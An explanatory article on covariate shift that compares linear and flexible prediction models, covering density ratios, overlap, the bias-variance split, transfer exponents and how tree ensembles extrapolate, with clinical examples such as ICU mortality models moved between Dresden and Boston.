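# Flexible and linear prediction models under covariate shift

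## What is covariate shift, and how is a loss of accuracy measured?

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a prediction model, called covariates, follow a different distribution in use than they did in training, while the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, trace the field to a paper Shimodaira published in 2000.

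Covariate shift affects the choice between linear and flexible models. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of a fixed set of input features. A flexible model, such as a random forest or a neural network, can fit curves, thresholds and interactions that nobody specified in advance. With enough data, the flexible model often predicts better in the population it was trained on. Whether it still predicts better in another population depends on the true relationship between the features and the outcome, how much the two populations overlap, the sample size and the tuning.

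For example, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, trained models to predict death in intensive care from 28 routine items such as age, heart rate and blood values. They used two sets of records. One covered 25,062 patients from surgical and anaesthetic units at the university hospital in Dresden. The other, the public database MIMIC-IV, held 94,458 records from five units of a hospital in Boston. The Boston patients were on average five kilograms heavier, and 7.3 percent of them died, compared with 5.7 percent in Dresden. The models were scored by AUROC, the chance, given here in percent, that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 50.

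When trained and tested in the same city, boosted trees scored 89.7 in Dresden and 88.5 in Boston. When tested in the other city, every model lost between 6 and 12 points. Logistic regression, the linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, lost the least, and a neural network lost the most. But an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per input, was the most accurate model after the change of city in both directions, so the model that lost the least was not the best one to use.

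### Source, target and overlap

Let $X$ stand for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. The source population, with distribution $P$, supplied the training data; the target population, with distribution $Q$, is the one in which the model has to work. Covariate shift means

$$P(X) \neq Q(X), \qquad P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X).$$

Under covariate shift, two patients with identical measurements face the same risk at either hospital, but one hospital sees more such patients. Medical statisticians also call this case-mix shift. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, give the example of a model built on adults and applied to children.

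Under concept shift, the second equation no longer holds, because the same inputs go with a different distribution of outcomes. The Dresden and Boston records show some concept shift as well as covariate shift, as is common in real transfers. Dresden probably recorded room air, 21 percent oxygen, for patients who were not on a ventilator. A low oxygen setting went with higher mortality in the models that Bohlen and colleagues trained on Boston data, but with lower mortality in those trained on Dresden data.

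Some papers define covariate shift more loosely. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) requires only the average outcome at each input, not the whole outcome distribution, to be the same in both populations. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* requires neither to be the same, so it does not distinguish covariate shift from concept shift.

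The density ratio measures how far the inputs have moved. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of $X$ in source and target, the ratio is

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

that is, how many times more common the input $x$ is in the target than in the source. Take a single input that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 in the source and at 1 in the target. Then $w(x) = e^{x - 1/2}$. Values near 0 are rarer in the target ($w \approx 0.6$), while values near 3 are about twelve times more common. The ratio has no upper limit here, a situation that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) takes up. The same ratio supplies the weights in importance weighting, a correction that makes the training data imitate the target at some cost in variance, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains.

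Nobody has to know the two densities to estimate their ratio. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, trained a classifier to guess which of two hospitals a patient came from, and turned its probabilities into

$$w(x) = \frac{\Pr(\text{target} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{source} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{n_P}{n_Q},$$

where $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the numbers of source and target cases. If the hospitals had the same kind of patients, the classifier could only guess. Across pairs of US hospitals its AUROC averaged 0.94. That is a large difference, although with 306 inputs per patient a classifier can also pick up quirks of record-keeping that have little to do with who dies.

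Overlap is the degree to which inputs found in the target also occur in the source, and it can fail in two ways. In the first, some inputs are rare in the source but more common in the target. In the bell-curve example, about 23 of every 1,000 target cases lie above 3, compared with one or two of every 1,000 source cases. A model trained on 1,000 source cases would therefore have only about one or two cases above 3 to learn from.

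Alternatively, the target may contain inputs that the source cannot produce, so that $p(x) = 0$ and the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ has no finite value. For example, a model that uses age as an input and was trained only on adults has this problem with every child. Predicting for such inputs is extrapolation in the full sense, and the definition of covariate shift cannot be applied to them. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that $P(Y \mid X)$ and $Q(Y \mid X)$ can be compared only on inputs that both populations share. For other inputs, the assumption that the relationship stays the same cannot be checked with source data.

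In a finite sample, the two failures are not sharply distinct, since a region with a tiny share of the source may hold no training cases. Checks on feature ranges can miss such gaps. Bohlen and colleagues used the convex hull, the smallest convex region that encloses a set of points, and found that the feature ranges of Dresden and Boston overlapped by more than 90 percent. The whole hull counts as covered, however few points lie in some parts of it.

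### The models

Linear regression predicts $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$, choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data. As Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, the model is linear in the features it is given, so it can fit a curve if the analyst adds $x_1^2$ as a feature beforehand. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients closer to zero.

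Three of the flexible methods build on decision trees. A tree splits the data with yes-or-no questions about one input at a time, such as "is the patient over 70?" Every case in a final group, or leaf, gets the same prediction, which is the average training outcome in that leaf. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random resample of the training data, and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting grows small trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds only a fraction of its prediction to the total. XGBoost is a widely used version of gradient boosting.

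BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) also adds up many small trees. It starts from a prior distribution that favours shallow trees with small leaf values, then draws many plausible sums of trees given the data, rather than growing the trees in a fixed order. The average of the draws is the prediction, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is.

A neural network passes the inputs through layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps that reduce the error.

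Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to every training input, and a ridge penalty keeps the fit smooth. A common measure of similarity between inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get farther apart.

### Squared error and its parts

The usual yardstick for numerical outcomes is mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between outcome and prediction. Write $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the average outcome among cases with input $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero at every $x$. For a fitted model $\hat f$ and a fresh case from the target,

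$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\varepsilon^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\hat f(X) - f(X))^2\big].$$

The first term is the noise, which no model using these inputs could predict, and the second is the excess error. Both are averages over the target, so both can change when the inputs shift. If outcomes are more erratic among the very old, an older target population raises the noise even for a perfect model. Hou and Xia note that a fit close to $f$ on average over the source may be far from it on average over the target, because the regions with the most weight in the target may have little weight in the source.

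Excess error splits again. Imagine drawing many training samples of the same size and refitting the model each time. At a given input $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

The first term is the squared bias, where bias is the gap between the average fit and the truth. The second is the variance, the scatter of the fits around their average. Suppose the truth at some input is 10. An inflexible model whose fits average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected excess error of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. A flexible model whose fits average 9.8 with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected excess error of 0.04 + 4 = 4.04. The totals are close, but the first is mostly bias and the second mostly variance, so more data would help the flexible model far more. When the truth lies outside the set of functions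 that a model can represent (misspecification), some bias remains however large the sample. Regularisation, meaning any device that restrains a fit, such as the ridge penalty or BART's prior, usually lowers the variance and raises the bias.

### Three measures of loss

"How much accuracy did the model lose?" has more than one answer. Let $R$ be the mean squared error on the target, $m_P$ a method trained on source data, and $m_Q$ the same method trained on target data. Three quantities are in use:

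$$\text{raw error} = R(m_P), \qquad \text{deterioration} = \frac{R(m_P)}{R(m_Q)}, \qquad \text{shortfall} = \frac{R(m_P)}{\min_k R(k_Q)}.$$

The minimum is over all the methods $k$ under comparison, each trained on the target. The names come from *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people value lotteries. Raw error measures how large an error a user can expect. Deterioration measures what the user would gain by collecting target data and retraining the same method, and shortfall measures what the user would gain by retraining with the best method available.

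An invented example shows how they come apart. The noise on the target is 4, so no model can do better than that.

| Method | Trained on source, error on target | Retrained on target | Deterioration | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Boosted trees | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Neural network | 12 | 6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Linear regression deteriorates least, but a method can deteriorate little because it was mediocre to begin with. The boosted trees deteriorate more and are still more accurate on the target, with an error of 8 against 10 for linear regression. The neural network beats linear regression when both train on the target, but it deteriorates so much that it does worse than linear regression when both train on the source. A method's shortfall equals its deterioration multiplied by $R(m_Q)/\min_k R(k_Q)$, the ratio of its error to the best method's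 error when all methods train on the target.

Raw error and shortfall always rank methods the same way on a single target, because shortfall divides every raw error by the same number, the best achievable error on that target. When they are averaged over several targets, the rankings can differ. Suppose the best achievable errors at two hospitals are 2 and 100, and model A has errors of 4 and 110 while model B has errors of 2.2 and 115. Model A has the lower average raw error (57 against 58.6), but model B has the lower average shortfall (about 1.13 against 1.55), because the raw average depends mostly on the noisy hospital.

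Subtracting two models' errors on the same target cancels the noise, but dividing them does not. In the table, the error of the boosted trees is 1.6 times what retraining would give, yet their excess error is four times as large (4 against 1). Andrews and colleagues compute the denominator of the deterioration ratio on the same target sample used for retraining. Deep trees can fit their own training sample almost perfectly, which makes the denominator too small and the deterioration too large. Using held-out target cases avoids this. Liu and colleagues use a similar measure, relative regret, which is the model's error on the target divided by the lowest error that any model of the same class could reach there, minus one.

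Medical studies often report a different measure, the change in score from source patients to target patients. The loss of 6 to 12 points in the Dresden and Boston models was a change of this kind. It doesn't separate a decline in the model's performance from a target population that is harder to predict. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an external check of 104 models of heart-disease risk, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the second figure was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike and therefore harder to rank. Scores can also rise. When Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, moved logistic regression models among ten US hospitals, the median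 change in AUROC was −0.018, but in at least a quarter of the transfers the score was higher than at the original hospital.

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. If a model doubled every patient's predicted risk, its AUROC would not change, but it would do badly on squared error, which applies to predicted probabilities as well as to numerical outcomes. Which model loses more accuracy can therefore depend on the measure used.

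All of these measures require outcomes from the target population, which people using a model developed elsewhere often do not have. When a hospital first adopts a risk score, it knows its patients' measurements but not which of them will die. It can use those measurements to estimate the density ratio and see how much its patients differ from the source population, but it cannot tell how much accuracy the score will lose as a result.

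## Why does error rise when the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same?

Once training ends, a model is a fixed function, and its error at a given input does not depend on which population the case came from. A shift changes how often each input turns up. Write $e(x) = \mathbb{E}[(\hat f(x) - f(x))^2]$ for the expected excess error at input $x$, averaged over the possible training samples. Then

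$$\text{source error} = \int e(x)\,p(x)\,dx, \qquad \text{target error} = \int e(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int e(x)\,w(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The last step requires the source to cover the target. Because the density ratio $w$ averages 1 over the source, the difference between the two errors is a covariance:

$$\text{target error} - \text{source error} = \operatorname{Cov}_P\big(w(X),\, e(X)\big).$$

Excess error rises if the model is least accurate at the inputs that are more common in the target, and falls if it is most accurate there. A rise is likely because a trained model is usually most accurate where source cases are plentiful, and $w$ tends to be large where they are scarce. Error where source cases are scarce can be high because of variance or bias, and linear and flexible models differ in which of these is mainly responsible.

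### A worked example

Take a single input $x$ between 0 and 1. The source spreads 5/6 of its cases evenly over the left half, from 0 to 0.5, and the remaining 1/6 evenly over the right half. The target does the reverse, so the density ratio is 1/5 on the left and 5 on the right. The true average outcome is

$$f(x) = \left|x - \tfrac12\right| - \tfrac12,$$

a V that falls from 0 at the left end to −0.5 in the middle and climbs back to 0 at the right end. The noise has variance 1, which is large beside a curve that moves by only half a unit. Hou and Xia use a V-shaped truth in their simulations too, with most source cases on one arm and most target cases on the other.

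The linear model is a straight line fitted by least squares. The flexible model divides the input range into ten equal bins and predicts, for each bin, the average outcome of the training cases in it. It works like a single decision tree with splits fixed in advance, and it can follow any shape, except for detail finer than a bin.

### Variance of a linear model

Suppose first that the truth really is a weighted sum of the features, $f(x) = x^\top\beta$, where the vector $x$ lists $d$ features, one of which may be the constant 1. Least squares computes

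$$\hat\beta = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\beta - \beta = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i x_i \varepsilon_i.$$

The coefficients are wrong only because of the noise $\varepsilon_i$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction at $x$ has variance of about $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, x^\top \Sigma_P^{-1} x$. Here $\Sigma_P = \mathbb{E}_P[XX^\top]$ is the source second-moment matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of features. Averaging over the target gives

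$$\text{variance on the target} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without a shift the product of the two matrices is the identity, the trace equals $d$, and the formula reduces to the textbook $\sigma^2 d/n$.

The formula before averaging shows which inputs add most to the error. *Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026), a paper on judging decision policies from logged data, gives the standard bound on the error of a single prediction, which is proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}x}\,/\sqrt{n}$, with $\hat\Sigma$ computed from the training inputs. The square root in the numerator measures how far $x$ lies from the origin in units of the training data's spread. The bound can therefore be larger for an input near the origin than for one farther away, if the training inputs vary little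 in the direction of the nearer input and a lot in the direction of the farther one.

For the line in the example, the features are 1 and $x$, and the two matrices are

$$\Sigma_P = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1/3\\ 1/3 & 1/6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_Q = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2/3\\ 2/3 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_P^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & -6\\ -6 & 18\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance at input $x$ is therefore $(18x^2 - 12x + 3)/n$. It is lowest at $x = 1/3$, the average source input, where it equals $1/n$. At $x = 1$ it is $9/n$, because an error in the slope matters more farther from the centre of the data. The trace is $3 - 4 - 4 + 9 = 4$, compared with 2 on the source, so the shift doubles the line's average variance from $2/n$ to $4/n$.

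Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend this to a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters. They study maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable; with normal noise, that is least squares. In place of the second-moment matrices they use the Fisher information, $\mathcal{I}_S$ on the source and $\mathcal{I}_T$ on the target, which records how sharply the average log-likelihood bends around the true parameters. If the model is correct and the sample is large enough, then with high probability

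$$\text{excess loss on the target} \le c\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $2\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The inverse source information stands for the scatter of the estimated parameters, and the target information for how much that scatter hurts in the target.

The second theorem gives a lower bound. For any method applied to the source data, there are true parameters for which the expected loss is at least the same trace divided by $50n$. The ordinary, unweighted fit is therefore optimal up to a constant and the logarithm in the upper bound.

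Two cases show how mild the penalty can be. The first is linear regression, where the $d$ inputs are independent standard normals in the source and each has standard deviation $s$ in the target, with mean vector $\alpha$. The trace is then $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 + s^2 d$. If each of ten inputs moves by one standard deviation and keeps its spread, the trace rises from 10 to 20. The loss still shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, even though the density ratio has no upper limit. The second case is logistic regression, where the inputs move a distance $r$ in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. The loss still grows, to the order of $(d + r^2)/n$, because the coefficient in that direction is estimated with noise even though its true value is zero.

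Reweighting the source to resemble the target does not help if the model can represent the true conditional distribution of the outcome at every input. Tian (2024), in the university slides *Lecture 3*, explains that this distribution has a lower expected loss at each input than any other. The same parameters are therefore best at every input, and so for every mixture of inputs. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) concludes that, with a correct model, minimising the training error also minimises the target error in large samples.

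Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is becoming the relevant case, since modern models have enough parameters to represent nearly anything. This seems insufficient as a defence of flexible models. The trace grows with the number of parameters, and the theorem applies only when the sample size exceeds a polynomial in that number. Even for linear regression, the threshold rises from the order of $d$ cases under a small shift to the order of $d^3$ under a large one. The proof also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is not true of large neural networks.

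### Variance of a local average

For the bins, let $P_C$ be the share of source cases in bin $C$ and $Q_C$ the share of target cases. About $nP_C$ training cases fall in the bin, so their average has variance $\sigma^2/(nP_C)$, and a target case meets that variance with probability $Q_C$. Adding up,

$$\text{variance on the target} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_C \frac{Q_C}{P_C}.$$

Without a shift, every ratio is 1 and the sum is the number of bins. This sum is a case of the trace formula, because averaging within bins is a linear regression with one feature per bin, equal to 1 inside the bin and 0 elsewhere. The second-moment matrices are then diagonal, with the shares on the diagonal. So the same formula applies to both the linear and the flexible model, but the flexible model has more coefficients, and each is estimated only from the cases in its own bin.

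In the example, each of the five bins on the left holds 1/6 of the source and 1/30 of the target, a target-to-source ratio of 1/5. Each of the five bins on the right holds 1/30 of the source and 1/6 of the target, a ratio of 5. The ratios sum to $5 \times \tfrac15 + 5 \times 5 = 26$, compared with 10 on the source. At $n = 500$, each right-hand bin has about 17 training cases, and those bins produce nearly all of the variance. Using fewer bins would reduce the variance but increase the bias.

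The multipliers are 4 for the line and 26 for the bins, and the gap widens quickly as overlap shrinks. Suppose the source puts only 1 percent of its cases on the right and the target puts 99 percent there. The multiplier is then 495 for the bins and about 12 for the line. As the source share on the right goes to zero, the multiplier for the bins grows without limit, but the multiplier for the line never exceeds 14 because the left half alone is enough to estimate an intercept and a slope. If that slope doesn't hold on the right half, the resulting error is bias.

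### Bias when the line is the wrong shape

No straight line matches a V, so least squares settles on the line that is closest on average, and "on average" means over the source. On the source, $x$ has variance 1/18 and its covariance with $f(x)$ is −1/72, which gives a slope of −1/4. The best line for the source is

$$\ell_P(x) = -\tfrac16 - \tfrac14 x, \qquad\text{and for the target, by symmetry,}\qquad \ell_Q(x) = -\tfrac{5}{12} + \tfrac14 x.$$

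The two fitted lines have slopes of opposite sign because most source cases lie on the falling arm of the V and most target cases on the rising arm. An analyst who fitted both lines would probably conclude that the effect of $x$ had reversed between the populations, as under concept shift, although $f$ is the same in both.

The squared bias of $\ell_P$ on the source is $5/288 \approx 0.017$. On the target it is the squared bias of the best target line, which is also 5/288, plus the average squared gap between the two lines:

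$$\frac{5}{288} + \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\Big(\tfrac{X}{2} - \tfrac14\Big)^2\right] = \frac{5}{288} + \frac{1}{48} = \frac{11}{288} \approx 0.038.$$

The first part is the error that even the best straight line makes on the target. The second is the extra error from fitting the line to the source's mixture of inputs instead of the target's. At the right end, where the true value is 0, the source line predicts −0.42 and the best target line predicts −0.17.

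Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, made this case central to the subject. As the sample grows, the best fit for the target weights each source case by the density ratio if the model is misspecified, and weights all cases equally if the model is correct. With moderate samples, the best weights lie between the two, because density-ratio weights remove bias but add variance. Ge and colleagues confirm the result for misspecified models by proving that in some such cases ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameters, while the weighted version converges to the right ones. In the example, weighting would turn the line towards $\ell_Q$, whose squared bias is still about twenty times that of the bins.

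The binned model is also misspecified, because its predictions are flat within each bin while the truth slopes. The truth changes by 0.1 across a bin of width 0.1, so the average squared gap between the truth and the bin average is $0.1^2/12 \approx 0.0008$. The shift doesn't affect this figure, because it changes how many cases fall in each bin but not where they lie within it. A shift within bins would change the figure, but the average squared gap in a bin could never exceed $0.1^2$.

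When 1 percent of source cases are on the right, the source line has a slope of −0.88, close to the −1 of the left arm. Its squared bias is 0.003 on the source but 0.26 on the target. The better the line fits the source, the less warning an analyst gets of the error on the target. If the source had no cases on the right, the line would be exactly right on every input the source can produce and badly wrong on the rest, with a squared bias of 1/3. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* therefore counts a linear model as correct only if it matches the truth on the inputs of both populations.

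### Which model wins

Adding squared bias and variance gives the excess error of each model, trained on the source throughout:

| Model | Training cases | Evaluated on | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 500 | Source | 0.0174 | 0.0040 | 0.021 |
| Line | 500 | Target | 0.0382 | 0.0080 | 0.046 |
| Ten bins | 500 | Source | 0.0008 | 0.0200 | 0.021 |
| Ten bins | 500 | Target | 0.0008 | 0.0520 | 0.053 |
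| Line | 1,100 | Source | 0.0174 | 0.0018 | 0.019 |
| Line | 1,100 | Target | 0.0382 | 0.0036 | 0.042 |
| Ten bins | 1,100 | Source | 0.0008 | 0.0091 | 0.010 |
| Ten bins | 1,100 | Target | 0.0008 | 0.0236 | 0.024 |

These formulas are for large samples. In a real sample, the number of cases per bin varies, and the fitted line varies somewhat more from sample to sample because it misses part of the V. Allowing for both raises the target errors to about 0.047 for the line and 0.056 for the bins at 500 cases, and to about 0.042 and 0.025 at 1,100 cases.

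With 500 training cases, the line and the bins have equal error on the source, but the line has lower error on the target. An analyst who compared them on held-out source data would see no reason to prefer either. With 1,100 cases, the bins have about half the line's error on the source and a little over half on the target. The two models have equal error on the target at roughly 600 cases. This number is proportional to the noise variance, so it would be about 2,400 with a noise variance of 4.

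With 500 cases, the shift more than doubles the excess error of both models. About five sixths of the linear model's increase comes from bias, while all of the binned model's increase comes from variance. More source data of the same kind would therefore remove the binned model's increase but barely reduce the linear model's.

This result depends on the true function being V-shaped. If it had been $f(x) = -x$ over the whole input range, the line would have had no bias, and its excess error on the target at 500 cases would have been 0.008, compared with 0.053 for the bins. The line would have had lower error than the bins at every sample size under the same shift.

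### How fast the error falls: the transfer exponent

With ten bins, the bias never falls below 0.0008 however many cases there are, so a sensible analyst would narrow the bins as data accumulate. The minimax rate describes how quickly the error can then shrink. It is the speed at which the best possible method's worst-case error falls as $n$ grows, where the worst case is over all true functions of a given smoothness. The usual smoothness condition is that $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ differ by at most a constant times $\lVert x - x'\rVert^\beta$. When $\beta = 1$, the function has a bounded slope, as the V does.

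Without a shift, cells of width $r$ give a squared bias of order $r^{2\beta}$. In $d$ dimensions there are about $r^{-d}$ cells, so the variance is of order $r^{-d}/n$. Choosing $r$ to balance the two gives an error of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which is $n^{-2/3}$ for a single input and $\beta = 1$.

A shift changes the variance, and Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, found a number that captures by how much. Let $B(x,r)$ be the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma \ge 0$ for which some constant $C > 0$ satisfies

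$$P\big(B(x,r)\big) \;\ge\; C\, r^{\gamma}\; Q\big(B(x,r)\big)$$

at essentially every target input $x$ and every radius $r$ up to the size of the input space. In words, as one zooms in on a target input, the source share may fall behind the target share, but no faster than $r^\gamma$.

If the density ratio is bounded, as in the worked example, $\gamma = 0$ and the shift increases error by only a constant factor. If the target contains a region that the source cannot reach, $\gamma$ is infinite. Intermediate values occur when the source density falls to zero at a point. For example, $\gamma = 3$ for a uniform target and a source density proportional to $|x|^3$. The exponent also applies when the density ratio does not exist. If the target lies on a flat sheet inside a three-dimensional source, $\gamma$ is the difference in dimension, 1. If the source lies on the sheet and the target fills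 the space, $\gamma$ is infinite, because data from the sheet give little information about the rest of the space.

The rate follows from the exponent through the earlier sum over cells. Each ratio $Q_C/P_C$ is at most of the order of $r^{-\gamma}$, and there are about $r^{-d}$ cells, so the sum grows no faster than $r^{-(\gamma+d)}$, and the shift acts like extra dimensions. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) works with the sum directly, which averages over the target instead of taking the worst cell. If this sum grows like $r^{-\gamma'}$, the error falls like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma')}$.

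For a uniform target on $[0,1]$ and a source density proportional to $x^3$, $\gamma'$ is 3 rather than $3 + 1$, because source data are sparse only in the cells near 0. With $\beta = 1$, the error falls at the rate $n^{-2/5}$, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ without the shift. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 316 times as much data under the shift, rather than about 32 times.

Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly also ask whether averages of many random trees reach that rate. Unlike the trees in an ordinary random forest, theirs place splits at random without looking at the data. Under the $x^3$ shift, the quantity that controls the variance is infinite with three or fewer trees, but five trees are enough for the best rate. A single random tree sometimes cuts a tiny cell near 0 with hardly any source cases, and pooling the cells of several trees widens the neighbourhood.

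A worst-case rate can be too pessimistic for a particular pair of populations. The rate $n^{-2/5}$ is the best guarantee that holds for every pair with the same $\gamma'$, and a method that uses one cell width everywhere attains it. For the $x^3$ source, a method can instead use wide cells near 0, where source cases are rare, and narrow ones elsewhere. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, reports a rate for this family of shifts that equals $n^{-1/2}$ here, so a tenfold cut in error needs 100 times the data.

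Zamolodtchikov's own theory replaces the transfer exponent, which fails when inputs have no upper limit. If the target then has the heavier tail, the ratio of shares grows without bound as one moves outwards, and $\gamma$ is infinite however mild the shift. The replacement is the transfer function

$$\mathcal{T}(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[p(X)^{-\gamma}\big],$$

which is large when many target cases fall where the source density $p$ is low. Let $\gamma^*$ be the point beyond which it becomes infinite. With source data only, the error falls like $n^{-\min(\gamma^*,\; 2\beta/(2\beta+d))}$, up to logarithms. High values of $\gamma^*$ are good here, and above $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$ the shift does not slow the rate at all.

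For example, if the source and target distributions are both exponential, $\gamma^*$ is the source mean divided by the target mean. With a single input and $\beta = 1$, the rate stays at $n^{-2/3}$ as long as the target mean is at most 1.5 times the source mean. It slows to $n^{-1/2}$ when the target mean is twice the source mean, and to $n^{-1/4}$ when it is four times the source mean. The theory's conditions exclude normal distributions and densities that fall to zero at a point, such as the $x^3$ source.

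Under the same theory, fitting the $n$ source cases together with $m$ target cases that have outcomes can give lower error than fitting either sample alone. When the target mean is twice the source mean and $m$ is between $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$, the error rate is $(nm)^{-1/3}$. For a million source cases and ten thousand target cases, that is about 0.0005, ignoring constants, compared with 0.001 for the source alone and 0.002 for the target alone. The gain comes from inputs where the two samples are about equally dense.

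Data on inputs alone help less than data that also include outcomes. Kpotufe and Martinet prove lower bounds for classification that hold even when the learner knows both input distributions exactly. Knowing the exact mix of patients a hospital treats would therefore not improve the rate at which error falls with more data, although it could still improve the constant factor.

*Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that a smoother true relationship cannot make up for poor coverage, even when the task is to estimate the average outcome in the target population, which is easier than prediction. Poor transfer can rule out the $1/n$ rate that is normal for an average, however many bounded derivatives the true relationship has. A correct linear model does reach $1/n$, even with an unbounded density ratio, because it makes a much stronger assumption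 than smoothness, that the formula which holds where there are source cases also holds where there are none. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that most theory for flexible models makes a comparable assumption, that the model class contains the true relationship, and that misspecified flexible models have had little systematic study.

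## What do random forests and Bayesian tree ensembles predict outside their training data?

In the V-shaped example, every bin held at least a few training cases. A target population can also contain inputs far from all training cases. A tree-based model still returns a prediction for these inputs, and the way its trees split determines that prediction.

### How a tree splits

A regression tree starts with all the training cases in one group. The algorithm tries every possible cut, meaning every input combined with every threshold between two neighbouring observed values. Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *Local Linear Forests*, give the standard rule for choosing among them. If a cut divides the cases into groups $C_1$ and $C_2$ with average outcomes $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_2$, the algorithm picks the cut with the smallest value of

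$$\sum_{i \in C_1}(Y_i - \bar Y_1)^2 + \sum_{i \in C_2}(Y_i - \bar Y_2)^2.$$

It then cuts each group in the same way, until the groups are small or further cuts gain too little.

Each split in a tree must leave training cases on both sides, because an empty group has no average. Every threshold therefore lies between the smallest and largest observed values of its input. The leaf for the highest values has no upper limit, and the leaf for the lowest values has no lower limit. Any input beyond the data, however distant, falls into one of these outer leaves, and the tree predicts that leaf's average.

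freerangestats.info's *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (2016) uses 100 training points with $x$ running from about 1 to 100 and outcomes of $3 + 0.3x$ plus noise. A single tree put its highest threshold at 84 and predicted 31 for everything above it, which is roughly the true value at $x = 92$, the middle of the last leaf. At $x = 150$ the tree still predicted 31, although the true value is 48. A random forest and XGBoost levelled off in about the same place, while linear regression's predictions kept rising.

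The same holds with many inputs, one input at a time. Take any input $x$ and move each of its coordinates to the nearest value within the range of the training data; call the result $\tilde x$. Every yes-or-no question in the tree has the same answer for $x$ as for $\tilde x$, so

$$\hat f(x) = \hat f(\tilde x).$$

Adding or averaging trees preserves this equation, so it applies to random forests, boosted trees and BART. If the oldest training patient was 84, a 100-year-old patient gets the same prediction as an 84-year-old with the same weight and blood values. Above 84, the prediction no longer changes with age, but it still varies with the other inputs.

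Forests and sums of trees differ when each input is within its range but the combination is new. Friedberg and colleagues write a forest's prediction as a weighted average of training outcomes,

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,Y_i, \qquad \alpha_i(x) = \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf 1\{X_i \in L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|},$$

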